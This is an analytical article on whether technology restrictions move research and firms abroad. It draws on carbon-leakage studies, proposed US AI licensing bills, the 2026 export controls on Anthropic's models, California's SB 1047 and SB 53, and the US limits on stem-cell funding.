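# Relocation of research and firms abroad in response to domestic technology restrictions

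## What can move when a technology is restricted

Technology restrictions are national, but the firms and scientists they affect can often do the same work in another country. When a government limits a line of research or a product, some of the work may continue abroad, along with the danger that prompted the limit. Governments have faced this problem with stem cells, clinical trials, cryptocurrency and genetic engineering, and now face it with artificial intelligence.

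Suppose a country bans training powerful AI models without a licence. Training, in which a model learns its abilities from huge amounts of data, requires thousands of specialised chips in large data centres. A company planning such a model could apply for a licence and accept the tests and delays. It could also rent a data centre in a country with no such law and train the model there, while keeping its headquarters and nearly all its staff at home. How much safer the law makes anyone in that case depends on exactly what it forbids and which parts of the company's work move abroad.

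### What each restriction leaves legal

Restrictions differ in how much they leave open at home, and so in what anyone gains by leaving.

| Restriction | What stays legal at home | What leaving gains | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withheld public funding | All of the work, on private or local money | Foreign grants | The 2001 US limits on federal money for research on human embryonic stem cells (hESCs) |
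| Required licence | The work, for whoever holds a licence | Escape from tests, delay and possible refusal | A drug regulator's approval of a clinical trial |
| Ban on an activity | None of the activity, though people may still be free to buy its products from abroad | The right to do the work at all | China's 2021 ban on Bitcoin mining |
| Ban on sale | Research, and often production for export | Little, since the home market stays shut to foreign-made goods too | Pesticides that European factories export but European farmers may not use |

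The legal category of a restriction only roughly predicts who will want to move abroad. A funding limit can be almost as restrictive as a ban for a university biologist with no private backer, while a licensing requirement may be only a minor nuisance for a well-funded company whose regulator acts quickly.

### Relocation, diversion and substitution

When people say an industry "moves abroad", they may mean relocation, diversion or substitution. In relocation, in the strict sense, an existing firm, laboratory or researcher moves restricted work to another country, as when a biologist closes a laboratory in San Francisco and reopens it in Cambridge. In diversion, existing operations stay in place but new investment or recruits go elsewhere, as when a steelmaker keeps its German furnaces running and builds its next plant in Turkey. In substitution, nobody moves, and foreign rivals expand to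 do what the restricting country no longer does. After the United States restricted two American AI models in June 2026, the Japanese lab Sakana advertised its own model as "frontier capability without the risk of export controls", Lawfare reported.

Studies can find little relocation of existing operations and still miss new investment that goes abroad. The European Union's emissions trading system requires power plants and factories to hold a permit for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit. *Climate Policy and The Energy Transition* (2026) summarises firm-level studies of the system and reports limited evidence of industrial relocation, but notes that some sectors and types of firm look more exposed to a loss of investment. A count of factory closures would not include that loss, because a company that builds a new plant abroad instead of at home need not close an existing one. Substitution,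 where a foreign rival grows in place of a domestic firm, is even harder to detect, since the rival might have grown anyway.

A company can also change its legal domicile without moving its staff. If a cryptocurrency exchange registers a new parent company in the Seychelles, its engineers may all stay where they are. People, equipment and work can also move separately. A Bitcoin miner can ship machines to Kazakhstan and stay home, a drug company in Boston can hire clinics in Poland to run its trial, and the AI developer in the example above sends a training run abroad but moves almost nobody. All of these can be regulatory arbitrage, which means choosing a place of business because its rules are lighter, but they do not all shift risk to the same degree. A new domicile alone does not make the work more or less dangerous, although it may change which government can inspect it.

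### The leakage rate

Climate economists have a number for this problem. If a country cuts its emissions and emissions elsewhere rise as a result, the leakage rate is

$$L = \frac{\text{rise in foreign emissions}}{\text{fall in domestic emissions}}$$

where both changes count only so far as the policy caused them. The German press service Science Media Center (2025) gives a simple example: the EU saves 100 tonnes of carbon dioxide, the rest of the world emits 50 tonnes more in direct response, and the leakage rate is 50%. The world is still 50 tonnes better off.

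The leakage rate can exceed 100%. *The Unintended Carbon Consequences of Bitcoin Mining Bans* (2024) identifies cases in which a ban on mining raises global emissions, which can happen when miners leave a country with clean electricity for one that burns coal. The rate can also fall below zero if a restriction leads domestic firms to invent cleaner technology and foreign firms copy it.

The same fraction can be applied to any technology restriction by replacing emissions with risk. It then measures the share of the intended reduction in risk that is cancelled by extra risk abroad. The fit is imperfect because a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same harm wherever it is emitted, while the same AI model may be more dangerous in one company's hands than in another's. The rate also combines relocation, diversion and substitution, which makes it convenient for measuring the damage but unhelpful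 for deciding what to do about it.

The measure of leakage comes from climate policy, where the most recent review is *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems* (Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola, 2026). Chen and colleagues statistically pooled published estimates and reviewed the literature qualitatively. Studies that forecast leakage with economic models generally report positive rates, but the estimates vary widely between trading schemes. Chen and colleagues found that rates are typically lower when the rules cover a larger share of the world's emissions and when the scheme includes measures against leakage.

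According to a policy paper from the Czech think tank AMO, simulations mostly put potential carbon leakage between 5% and 25%, whereas studies of actual trade flows into and out of the EU scheme find very little. The OECD working paper *How different climate policies affect carbon leakage through trade* derives leakage rates for manufacturing from data for pairs of countries and sectors, and finds a median of around 3% and an average of 14%. The average is much higher than the median because a few pairs have very high leakage rates and most have rates near zero. Small open economies and basic metals are among those with high rates.

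The gap between forecasts and measurements of leakage comes partly from the policies themselves. *Factsheet Klimaallianzen* (2026), from Germany's environment agency, the Umweltbundesamt, points to mostly low carbon prices and the protective measures that governments adopted alongside them. It adds that companies cannot easily relocate physical plants and that many other factors affect where they build. The gap also comes partly from the difficulty of attribution. Resources for the Future's *Leakage in Climate Policy Discourse* notes that even where production has shifted, it is difficult to show that the carbon price caused the shift. A study can therefore find little leakage either because little occurred or because it could not separate leakage from other shifts in production.

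The carbon figures are therefore of limited use for AI. The low measured rates come from mild, deliberately softened policies applied to things like blast furnaces. A strict licence with no softening would be closer to what the modellers simulate, and a training run is easier to move than a blast furnace. It would be a mistake to take 3% as the default for AI, and probably also to treat 25% as a ceiling.

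### What an AI licence would cover

An AI licensing regime prohibits training or releasing certain AI models without government permission. Whether a model needs a license could depend on the amount of compute used to train it, its capabilities, or who developed it. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that the law should cover large AI developers rather than particular models or their uses. A company can escape a rule about domestic training runs by moving a single run abroad, but it would have to restructure or leave the country to escape a rule that applies to the company itself.

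The stage at which a licence is required matters at least as much. Requiring a licence to train a model gives developers a reason to train it abroad. Requiring one to release a model to customers in the country works more like the ban on sale in the table, because it applies wherever the model was trained.

The United States has no statute of either kind. Several bills would create one:

- Senator Josh Hawley's bill of September 2025 would set up mandatory federal review of the most powerful models, under the Department of Energy, with fines of at least $1 million a day for noncompliance, according to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*.
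- Senate negotiators were working in September 2026 on a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI firms and let the government block unsafe models, as Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported. It would also override state AI laws.
- The furthest-reaching bill comes from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. It would ban superintelligence outright, pause advanced development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence has rules in place, and then require federal approval before deployment, with prison terms of up to 20 years for some violations (Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, has the details).

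The Sanders–Casar bill would cover both the training and release of AI models. *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a permit system for work on "advanced" AI. The department could adjust the threshold as the technology advances and would have full access to developers' data centres. The sponsors seem concerned that development could move abroad. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would commit the United States to seek international agreements and use export controls to prevent superintelligence from being built anywhere. In September, Cappelletti thought the bill was unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress. By November 11, after the midterm elections, Wilkins saw it gaining support ahead of an incoming Democratic majority, though it was unclear whether moderate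 Democrats would back it.

President Trump's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (June 2, 2026), told agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. A classified test of hacking ability would determine which models qualify. Under Section 3(c), nothing in that part of the order authorises a mandatory licensing or preclearance requirement for new models.

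### The June 2026 restrictions on Anthropic

Ten days later the Commerce Department sent a letter to Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude models. Anthropic had just released Fable 5 to the public but kept the more powerful Mythos 5 for selected customers because of that model's ability to find and exploit software flaws. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter required a licence before any export, re-export or transfer of either model, including to any foreign person anywhere. This covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality on short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone.

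The trigger was a report, said to be from Amazon researchers, of a way around Fable's safeguards. Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, described the bypass as making a cyber weapon operable. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the demonstration had turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find.

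The Commerce Department had sent such letters before, mostly to stop particular chip sales to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that this letter was unusually broad because it barred every foreign national in the world from a whole product. Mayer Brown adds that Commerce had long told industry that using software remotely is not an export.

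On June 26 a second letter exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the requirement as it applied to Mythos. Commerce ended the directive on June 30, according to Digital Policy Alert's timeline, and Fable became available worldwide again the next day. In return, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks proactively, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity. Mythos stayed limited to approved US organisations.

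Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that this amounted to a licensing regime, because the government wanted Fable off the market for everyone, used export law as the nearest available tool, and showed that it could do so again. In the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner argues more broadly that the steps together create a licence, even though no single step does. His best evidence is how OpenAI then released GPT-5.6. On June 26 the company limited the model to a small group of partners at the government's request, and on July 8 Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch.

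A developer that has watched a competitor lose its main product overnight seems likely to ask the government before releasing a model, whatever the executive order says about voluntary participation. But this falls short of a licensing regime, because a normal licence comes with criteria that an applicant can try to meet, and the government published none. Rozenshtein also noted in mid-June that the government reportedly had no plans to apply the same controls to comparable models from other companies. The letter restricted who could have access to finished models but set no condition on training, so it gave Anthropic little reason to train abroad.

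It gave other people reasons to act, though. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said in response that countries should "build out and diversify" away from a few American providers, according to *Canadian PM warns US restrictions on Anthropic show danger* (Associated Press, 2026). His speech and Sakana's advertisement both point towards substitution, but they are weak evidence that much of it has happened. Rozenshtein also saw a risk of diversion, because American labs would struggle to recruit foreign researchers if export rules barred them from the models they work on. The American companies mostly asked for clearer law. Anthropic repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent process set out in statute. Executives at other frontier developers told Politico that improvised control was worse than anything the Biden administration had proposed,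 according to *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026).

American AI developers did not get clearer law in 2026. The Trump administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework in early August but kept it secret. It was still unpublished on October 13, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reported that outsiders did not know which models it covered. On September 29, six AI companies signed an accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. American developers still do not need permission to train a model of any size.

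## Three views of whether restriction only moves the risk

If the United States required a licence to train powerful AI models, the effect on safety would depend on how American and foreign companies responded. Some people expect American companies to leave. Others think that frontier developers, the companies that train models near the limit of current capability, could not leave. A third group thinks it hardly matters who leaves, because foreign companies would do the restricted work anyway. Much of the debate has been about California, where OpenAI, Anthropic and many smaller AI companies have their headquarters and where legislators have tried several times to regulate them.

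### Firms leave

The pro-market newsletter article Human Progress' *Will the US Be a Safe Harbor for AI—Or a Roadblock?* makes the general case, and opponents of Californian regulation have supplied the details. Their combined argument runs:

1. Capital goes wherever governments treat it well, and capital includes the skills in people's heads as well as money.
2. AI work is mostly software and talent, so little ties it to one place. Inference Magazine's *AI and Jurisdictional Choice* predicts that it will become more mobile still, as AI agents do a larger share of companies' work and can hop between data centres.
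3. Some government will always offer light rules. Human Progress suggests Singapore, Estonia, the United Arab Emirates and El Salvador. Closer to home, Texas Public Policy Foundation's *The California Approach* promises a warm welcome in Texas to companies driven out of California.
4. A company can escape a rule about developing AI by developing it somewhere else. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) contrasts this with most technology regulation, which applies only once a product reaches consumers.
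5. The work therefore continues under less oversight, and the country that restricted it loses the industry too.

Human Progress suggests that AI could move abroad if the United States tries to license it, as merchant shipping did. Shipowners can register their vessels in a foreign country to get lower taxes and lighter labour law, a practice known as flying a flag of convenience. Panama, Liberia, the Marshall Islands and Hong Kong now account for over half of the world's maritime freight capacity, while the American share has fallen from 50% in the 1950s to 0.57%.

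Shipping shows how easily a company can move its registration, but it is a poor guide to how easily a company can move its work. An owner who changes a ship's flag goes on sailing the same ship on the same routes. An AI company that registered in Singapore but kept its chips and engineers in the United States would still be training its models under American law. The suggested host countries are also an odd mixture. Estonia belongs to the European Union, which Human Progress lists among the heavy regulators, and the case for El Salvador is mostly about tax.

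After the US government cut off access to two Anthropic models in June 2026, the libertarian columnist Thomas Knapp urged AI companies to move their operations out of the country. In The Garrison Center's *If the US Government Won't Respect Freedom of Speech*, he proposed that they look for a government willing to promise not to interfere with them in return for investment in infrastructure and a reasonable tax rate.

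The most detailed warnings came in 2024, during the fight over SB 1047, a bill by California state senator Scott Wiener. It would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to guard against catastrophic harm, include a way to shut a model down completely, and hire outside auditors. Penalties would have started at 10% of the cost of the computing power and risen to 30% for later violations.

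The California Chamber of Commerce led a coalition of business groups against the bill. Much of CalChamber's *Floor Alert* (2024) concerns liability. The coalition argued that a developer could be liable for harm from a modified version of its model even if someone else made the modification, and compared this to blaming an engine's designer for whatever others later built around the engine. It also expected identity checks on customers of large computing clusters to drive some of them away from American cloud providers. The venture capital association NVCA (2024) thought the burden would be greatest for startups and that developers would move to other states or countries.

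### The Encina study

The boldest forecast was in Encina Advisors' *Economic Impacts of 2024 Bills* (2024), a short slide deck that CalChamber publicised. Encina concluded that "substantial portions" of California's AI industry would close or leave the state, but gave no estimate of how many companies that meant. Its reasoning has roughly three steps:

- California has a great deal to lose. It had 32 of the 50 most promising private AI companies on a Forbes list, and Bay Area AI startups raised $27.4 billion in 2023, or 52.6% of the world total.
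- Liability under the bill would be uncertain. Companies could not tell which expenses counted towards the $100 million threshold, and researchers had shown in 2023 that a single type of attack could get past the safeguards of many leading models, so developers might be unable to affirm that their models posed no unreasonable risk.
- Uncertain liability would make companies close or move, and the state would lose their taxes.

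The last step is an assumption. Encina did not compare the cost of complying with the cost of moving, or look at how companies had responded to similar liability elsewhere. Its source for the problem with the threshold was a question-and-answer piece from Andreessen Horowitz, which was campaigning against the bill.

The tax figures are also unreliable. The 111,259 jobs and $1.86 billion of income tax are for a statistical category that covers research across the physical, engineering and life sciences, not just AI companies. Encina also described a rise in capital gains tax from $7.6 billion to $17.6 billion as 32%, when it is about 132%. CalChamber's *AI Models Bill Will Hurt Economy, State Industry Leadership, Study Concludes* repeated the mistake, which weakened their own case by understating the growth.

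In the study, Encina guessed that companies leaving California would prefer other American states, which have their own AI centres and are cheaper to move to than another country. A federal law would apply in those states too, so even if Encina had been right about California, a federal licence would not necessarily send the same companies overseas.

### Frontier developers stay

Two essays from early 2026 argue that the largest companies are stuck. The policy writer Leicht, in *Can You Poach A Frontier Lab?*, was answering Europeans who hoped to attract Anthropic during its dispute with the Pentagon. Redwood Research's *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, from an AI safety research group, considers a company that wants to escape American control altogether. Their premises, together with one of Wiener's, are:

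1. A frontier developer needs enormous numbers of chips. Most of its chips are probably in the United States, and American allies could not supply as many in time.
2. It needs American investors, banks and stock markets.
3. It cannot move hundreds or thousands of staff in secret, and what individuals could carry away in their heads would not be enough to compete.
4. It needs customers in the place it is leaving, and the law can follow it there. Fortune (2024) reported Wiener's reply to the threat of flight, which was that SB 1047 would apply to any company serving Californians, wherever it had its headquarters.
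5. The president could block the departure of chips, money and trained models under existing law, and probably would.
6. Companies therefore cannot use the threat of leaving as a bargaining chip.

The argument applies only to the largest developers. A startup with twenty employees and rented computing power has far less to leave behind, and the government might not notice if it moved. So Human Progress, which has startups in mind, and Redwood Research could both be right.

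Wiener's point about customers depends on how legislators write the law. Andreessen Horowitz found no requirement in SB 1047 that a developer do business in California or deal with Californians. Because courts presume that state laws don't apply outside the state, the firm's lawyers concluded that the bill could not cover developers elsewhere and that a company could avoid it by leaving California, though no court ruled on the question.

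### Foreign rivals fill the gap

A restriction could also fail without a single company leaving. The argument for this is:

1. Foreign developers are close behind. Andreessen Horowitz wrote in 2024 that Chinese companies were rapidly catching up with the most advanced American models.
2. A national restriction burdens domestic developers and leaves foreign ones alone. CalChamber's coalition warned that the countries that came to dominate AI might not follow California's rules.
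3. Customers and investors can turn to foreign suppliers, and domestic companies can build their next data centre abroad while keeping everything they already have at home.
4. Whatever can be done, someone will do. Knapp used this as a further reason for American companies to leave, but it works just as well if they stay.
5. A government could therefore keep all of its developers and still get little of the risk reduction it wanted. A lack of departures proves very little.

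The events of June 2026 gave this argument some support. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, point out that the Chinese company Z.ai released a freely downloadable model the day after Washington's letter to Anthropic, and they see the release as a response. But training a large model takes much longer than a day, so the letter can have affected only when Z.ai released the model and how the company marketed it.

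Graylin and Rosenwasser note that China requires a security assessment before any public release and that developers there had registered more than 700 models by the end of 2025. Work that shifted to a Chinese company would still be regulated, though under different rules that might be worse at preventing the harms that worried American legislators. Graylin and Rosenwasser do not conclude that the United States must avoid regulating.

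Leicht accepts parts of more than one view. He rules out an outright move by Anthropic for now, but he wants American developers to put a sizeable minority of their computing power and business in allied democracies. If they did so because of an American licence, it would count as diversion, not relocation.

### OpenAI's threat to leave Europe

On May 24, 2023, while the EU was settling the text of its AI Act, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told journalists that the company would try to comply but would "cease operations" in Europe if it could not. Thierry Breton, the EU's internal market commissioner, replied that the rules were not negotiable. Two days later Altman wrote that OpenAI was excited to keep operating in Europe and "of course" had no plans to leave. DW's *OpenAI CEO rolls back threat to quit Europe over regulation* (2023) reports the exchange.

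Altman had also told Reuters that he expected the EU to soften the draft, so his remark looks more like lobbying than a plan to leave. OpenAI still serves European customers, although the Act's transparency and documentation requirements have applied to new general-purpose models since August 2025.

Altman was threatening to stop selling in Europe, not to move research out of it. Companies do sometimes carry out smaller versions of that threat. In 2024 Andreessen Horowitz cited Meta and Apple, which had announced that they would hold back AI products from the EU, as evidence that developers might cut off California too. Withholding a product can hurt customers, but it is not leakage. If a regulator worries about what a model might do to people in its country, a company that refuses to sell it there removes that danger, at least as long as nobody brings the model in by another route.

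### The predicted exodus from California

OpenAI (2024) wrote to Wiener in August that SB 1047 would lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave California for better opportunities elsewhere. The company also quoted Representative Zoe Lofgren, who saw a real risk that companies would incorporate in other places or not release models in the state, neither of which would require engineers to move.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, so the forecasts were never tested. In his veto message, he noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, the same count that Encina had used (Governor of California, 2024). Newsom clearly had the industry's importance in mind, but that does not show that the predicted exodus was the reason for his veto.

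Tesla, Oracle and Hewlett Packard Enterprise have moved their headquarters out of California, and Andreessen Horowitz offered Tesla and Hewlett Packard as precedents. But Hewlett Packard Enterprise moved to Houston for lower costs and easier recruitment, according to a headline in Andreessen Horowitz's own footnotes. Another of the firm's examples, Apple's campus in North Carolina, was an expansion, and Apple kept its headquarters in California.

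A threat to leave can also work even if no one leaves. In September 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI executives had discussed leaving California as a last resort if state regulators blocked the company's plan to become a for-profit business. Hoodline's *OpenAI Denies WSJ Claim Executives Weighed California Exit Amid Regulatory Heat* (2025) reports the company's denial. The following month Altman assured the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, that OpenAI would stay and expand. Bonta did not oppose the plan, and Asianet Newsable relays a report that the assurance helped win approval.

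That same month Newsom vetoed a bill to restrict children's access to companion chatbots. According to PYMNTS's *Newsom Veto Signals Growing Caution on Implementing AI Regulations* (2025), he feared that technology companies would flee. In his veto message, Newsom instead argued that keeping children away from AI would not prepare them for a world full of it.

California could lose tax revenue if technology companies left. Income tax withheld by companies such as Apple, Nvidia and Alphabet has grown with the AI boom and contributes an estimated $10 billion to a state budget of roughly $320 billion, according to Claims Journal's *AI Regulation Battle Looms in California Despite Trump Threats*. Catherine Bracy, who runs the advocacy group TechEquity, called companies' threat to leave "the ace up their sleeves" and said they use it often.

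Redwood Research may well be right that a frontier developer could not leave the United States, but Californian politicians might still weaken or abandon a rule for fear that the developer would move to Texas. The public would then lose protection even though no work had moved. The leakage rate does not capture this loss, because it applies only to restrictions that governments adopt.

### What developers did after SB 53

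In September 2025 Newsom signed a lighter law, SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026. California's Legislative Analyst's Office (2026), which advises the legislature on budgets, says the law mostly requires public reporting. Developers of frontier models must report on capabilities, intended uses, risks and safety incidents, and large developers must also publish a safety framework every year. The law also protects whistleblowers.

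No frontier developer seems to have left California because of SB 53, although the evidence is a handful of cases and not a full count:

- OpenAI gave its promise to stay and expand within weeks of the law's signing.
- Anthropic signed a deal to make its Claude models available across California's state agencies and local governments, which Washington Examiner's *Newsom bets California government on Trump-scrutinized Anthropic AI* describes.
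- Elon Musk's company xAI objected to a separate Californian law on disclosing training data, and went to court. As of July 2026 it was appealing against a judge's refusal to suspend the law, according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026).

In September 2026, Governor Newsom signed an order that set up a working group on strengthening the state's AI safety laws. Anthropic then wrote to him on October 15 to ask for tougher rules. Stanciuc (2026) writes in *Anthropic tells Governor Gavin Newsom courts should be able to block* that the company proposed having independent evaluators report dangers to the attorney general, who could ask a court to pause a model that posed a near-term risk of catastrophe. The court's order could cover public release, internal use or continued development. Anthropic also asked for outside auditors based at the leading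 developers and paid from a state-run fund, and for risk reports at least every six months.

Anthropic's request for a court power to stop further work on a model is some evidence against the view that serious regulation will make developers leave. That power goes well beyond SB 53, and a company planning to leave would have little reason to request it. But a letter commits a company to little, and the proposed power would apply only in extreme cases. Anthropic also probably had more reason than most to want a judge to decide, because the Commerce Department's letter had forced it to switch off two models that June. OpenAI's letter, five days later, supported shutdown controls and in-house auditors but not court orders to block models.

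The state's recommendations, published in November, include letting officials order an immediate emergency shutdown of AI systems they consider dangerous, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026). If legislators grant that power, companies' reactions will be more informative than their reactions to SB 53.

### Why a light law is a weak test

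A company that cares only about its own costs will leave if

$$B_{\text{home}} - B_{\text{abroad}} > M$$

where $B$ is the burden of the rules in each place and $M$ is the full cost of moving, including whatever the company loses by no longer being at home. If the company stays, an observer learns that $M$ is larger than the difference in burden, and nothing more.

Suppose that reporting under a disclosure law costs a developer $20 million a year. The developer stays, so moving must cost more than the $20 million a year it would save, which nobody doubted. Now suppose that a licence holds back the developer's best model for six months and costs it $5 billion in sales. The earlier decision to stay says nothing about whether moving costs more or less than $5 billion. (These figures are only for illustration.)

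The real burden of SB 53 may be smaller still. In a press release from the California State Senate, Jessica Newman, who directs an AI security programme at the University of California, Berkeley, said the law builds on companies' voluntary commitments. A company that already publishes its safety plans gains little by escaping a law that requires it to do so. Moving to another state might not help much, because other states are also adopting frontier safety laws, with New York's due to apply from 2027. SB 53 has also been in force for less than a year, which is too short a time for many decisions about new sites to show up.

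SB 1047 would have been a better test, at least in its early form. The April 30, 2024 version would have required developers to determine that a model was safe before starting to train it, according to a letter from a coalition that included the software trade group SIIA (2024). That is close to a training licence, except that the developer would have made the decision itself.

The Legislative Analyst's Office has also reviewed a proposed ballot initiative that would go further. A new state commission would certify frontier AI companies each year and could, in limited circumstances, delay increases in their systems' capabilities. Fines could reach 20% of a company's Californian revenue, and some deliberate violations would carry two to six years in prison. The office called it "uncertain" whether companies would change their research or investment plans in response. The initiative would cover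 companies that do substantial AI research and development in California, so it seems a company could avoid it by doing the research elsewhere, as Andreessen Horowitz described.

If companies had stayed in California under a law like that, it would have been strong evidence that a national licence of similar strictness would not drive them abroad. Moving from San Francisco to Austin is much easier than moving to Abu Dhabi, so a burden too small to cause the first move would be unlikely to cause the second. SB 53 supports only the much weaker inference that disclosure rules do not drive frontier developers out.

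### Where the views part

People who hold these views could agree on everything that has happened so far and still disagree about a licence, because they expect different things from it:

| Question | Firms leave | Frontier developers stay | Foreign rivals fill the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who moves? | Startups first, then larger companies | Perhaps individuals and small firms, but not frontier developers | Possibly nobody, though customers and new investment go abroad |
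| How fast? | Soon after the rule bites | Too slowly to escape notice | Customers can switch in days, while new capability takes longer |
| To where? | Any country with light rules and low taxes | Nowhere has enough chips and capital | Wherever capable developers already work, above all China |
| What holds them? | Very little | Chips, capital, staff, customers and the home government | It hardly matters |
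| Can governments respond? | Not well, since they compete for the same companies | Yes, by blocking the exit or regulating sales | Only if the response also reaches foreign developers |

The answers may differ across the industry. A startup might leave within weeks while a company with several giant data centres stays for decades, and some customers of both might switch to a Chinese model in the meantime. Speed matters a great deal to a government that hopes to correct its mistakes. If companies take years to move, legislators have time to notice and extend the rule to anyone who sells in the country, but if they take only a few months, the government needs that power in place before the licence takes effect.

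## Whether scientists leave: US limits on stem-cell funding

Opponents of SB 1047 predicted an exodus from California, but the prediction was never tested because the bill didn't become law. In 2001, American biologists had made a similar prediction about US limits on funding for human embryonic stem-cell research, which did take effect. The limits lasted from August 9, 2001, to March 9, 2009, long enough for researchers to compare job offers, moves, publications and commercial projects in the field with those in unrestricted fields.

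### What the 2001 policy did

Human embryonic stem cells come from embryos a few days old and can turn into any type of cell in the body. Biologists hope to grow replacement tissue from them for people with illnesses such as diabetes and Parkinson's disease. Extracting the cells normally destroys the embryo, which is the main reason people object to the research. The extracted cells keep dividing in a dish, so many laboratories can share one population, called a cell line, without using another embryo.

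Since 1996 Congress has barred federal money for research that destroys embryos. When James Thomson of the University of Wisconsin first isolated human embryonic stem cells (hESCs) in 1998, the company Geron paid for the work. In August 2000 the Clinton administration decided that federal grants could pay for research on a cell line if someone else had paid to create it. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most basic medical research at American universities, invited grant applications. In April 2001 the Bush administration stopped the review of those applications while it reconsidered the policy.

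Under President Bush's policy, federal grants could pay for research on human embryonic stem cell (hESC) lines that already existed on August 9, 2001, but not for creating or studying newer lines (Furman, Murray and Stern 2012, *Growing Stem Cells*). The policy did not restrict private, state or local money, so in most states biologists with enough private funding could legally do all of the work. It also released some federal money for the first time, because the Clinton administration had never got as far as awarding grants. In 2005 the federal government spent about $24 million on hESC research, out of roughly $550 million for stem cells of all kinds.

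Bush had said that more than sixty stem-cell lines would qualify for federal funding, but five years later Levine (2006), in *Policy Considerations for States Supporting Stem Cell Research*, counted only 21. All of them had been grown on a layer of mouse cells, which complicated any use in patients. Biologists had also found that lines develop abnormalities as they age.

Anyone studying newer lines also had to keep that work away from equipment and buildings the NIH had paid for. Arnold Kriegstein, who ran the stem-cell institute at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), said accounting for every shared expense would have been "a nightmare", according to Capitol Weekly's *Study sees stem-cell gold rush*. The alternative was to build separate facilities.

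### The departures that made news

In July 2001 Roger Pedersen, a leading stem-cell biologist at UCSF, announced he was moving to Cambridge, England. Times Higher Education's *US fears brain drain to UK* (2001) reported that he wanted to continue his research "with public support". In April he had to suspend privately funded work on campus. Britain's Medical Research Council rushed through a grant for him under a scheme that offered up to £1 million without requiring a detailed research proposal. Another stem-cell researcher had moved from Harvard to Oxford, and the council said several more had approached it.

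Pedersen clearly relocated, but the August policy cannot have caused his move, because he announced it weeks before the policy existed. Levine notes that Pedersen blamed political uncertainty. Britain was also unusually attractive then, because the House of Lords had agreed in January to allow embryo cloning for research.

Mahendra Rao, the NIH's stem-cell chief, blamed the policy when he resigned and did not expect it to change for a couple of years (Pallarito, *NIH stem cell chief resigns*). He left for Invitrogen, a California biotechnology company. Because the restriction did not apply to private money, Rao could escape it without leaving the country.

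### Job offers and intentions

To get numbers rather than more anecdotes, Aaron Levine, then a doctoral student at Princeton, surveyed 1,033 stem-cell scientists at American universities and non-profit institutes in autumn 2005 and received 365 usable responses. In January 2006 he put similar questions to 3,751 biochemists and physiologists, to measure how inclined biomedical scientists in general were to move, and received 1,029 usable responses.

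California Stem Cell Report's *Hard Data* (2006) compares job offers received by stem-cell scientists and other scientists who ran their own laboratories. The stem-cell scientists were 1.6 times as likely as the others to have received an offer in the previous year and 5.3 times as likely to have received one from abroad. About 12% of the stem-cell scientists had offers from both abroad and within the United States, and they were 7.5 times as likely as the others to have both. Nearly 34% of the offers that stem-cell scientists reported came from California, compared with 11% for the other group.

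The international ratio is striking, but Levine himself wrote that scientists had reported too few foreign offers for firm conclusions. BioEdge's *Are Stem Cell Scientists Migrating?* noted this caveat and added that a job offer need not lead to a move. Universities also compete for people in any exciting new field, so some of the extra offers would probably have come without the policy. Levine surveyed only scientists at American institutions, so he missed anyone who had emigrated between 2001 and 2005. Only about a third of his stem-cell respondents had worked with human embryonic cells.

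Answers to Levine's questions about the future suggest moves mainly within the country. About 34% of stem-cell laboratory heads thought they would probably leave their institution within three or four years, compared with 21% of the others. Those in states with restrictive laws rated their chance of leaving about 1.1 points higher on a ten-point scale, after adjusting for age, tenure and anything that made a state unattractive to all biomedical scientists.

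Among postdoctoral researchers and students, 21% of those in stem-cell research and 7% of those in other fields named another country as their preferred destination. Levine attributed the difference to the larger number of foreigners in stem-cell research, many of whom might have wanted to go home anyway.

In *State Stem Cell Policies and the Geographic Preferences*, Levine (2007) asked scientists to name the three states where they would most like to work. States with supportive policies made up 66% of the answers from scientists who used or expected to use human embryonic stem cells, compared with 32% of the answers from other biomedical scientists. When asked for the most important factor in a move, 37% of laboratory heads chose the strength of the collaborators they would have, and only 15% chose state funding for stem cells. A foreign grant cannot easily replace the good collaborators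 a biologist would leave behind.

### Who actually moved

The addresses on scientists' papers are better evidence of relocation than job offers are. Between 1998 and 2008, American hESC researchers who moved to a new city went abroad about as often as other life scientists did. The share going abroad rose briefly in 2003, but the rise was not statistically significant compared with life scientists in general. After 2005, hESC researchers were, if anything, less likely than others to go abroad.

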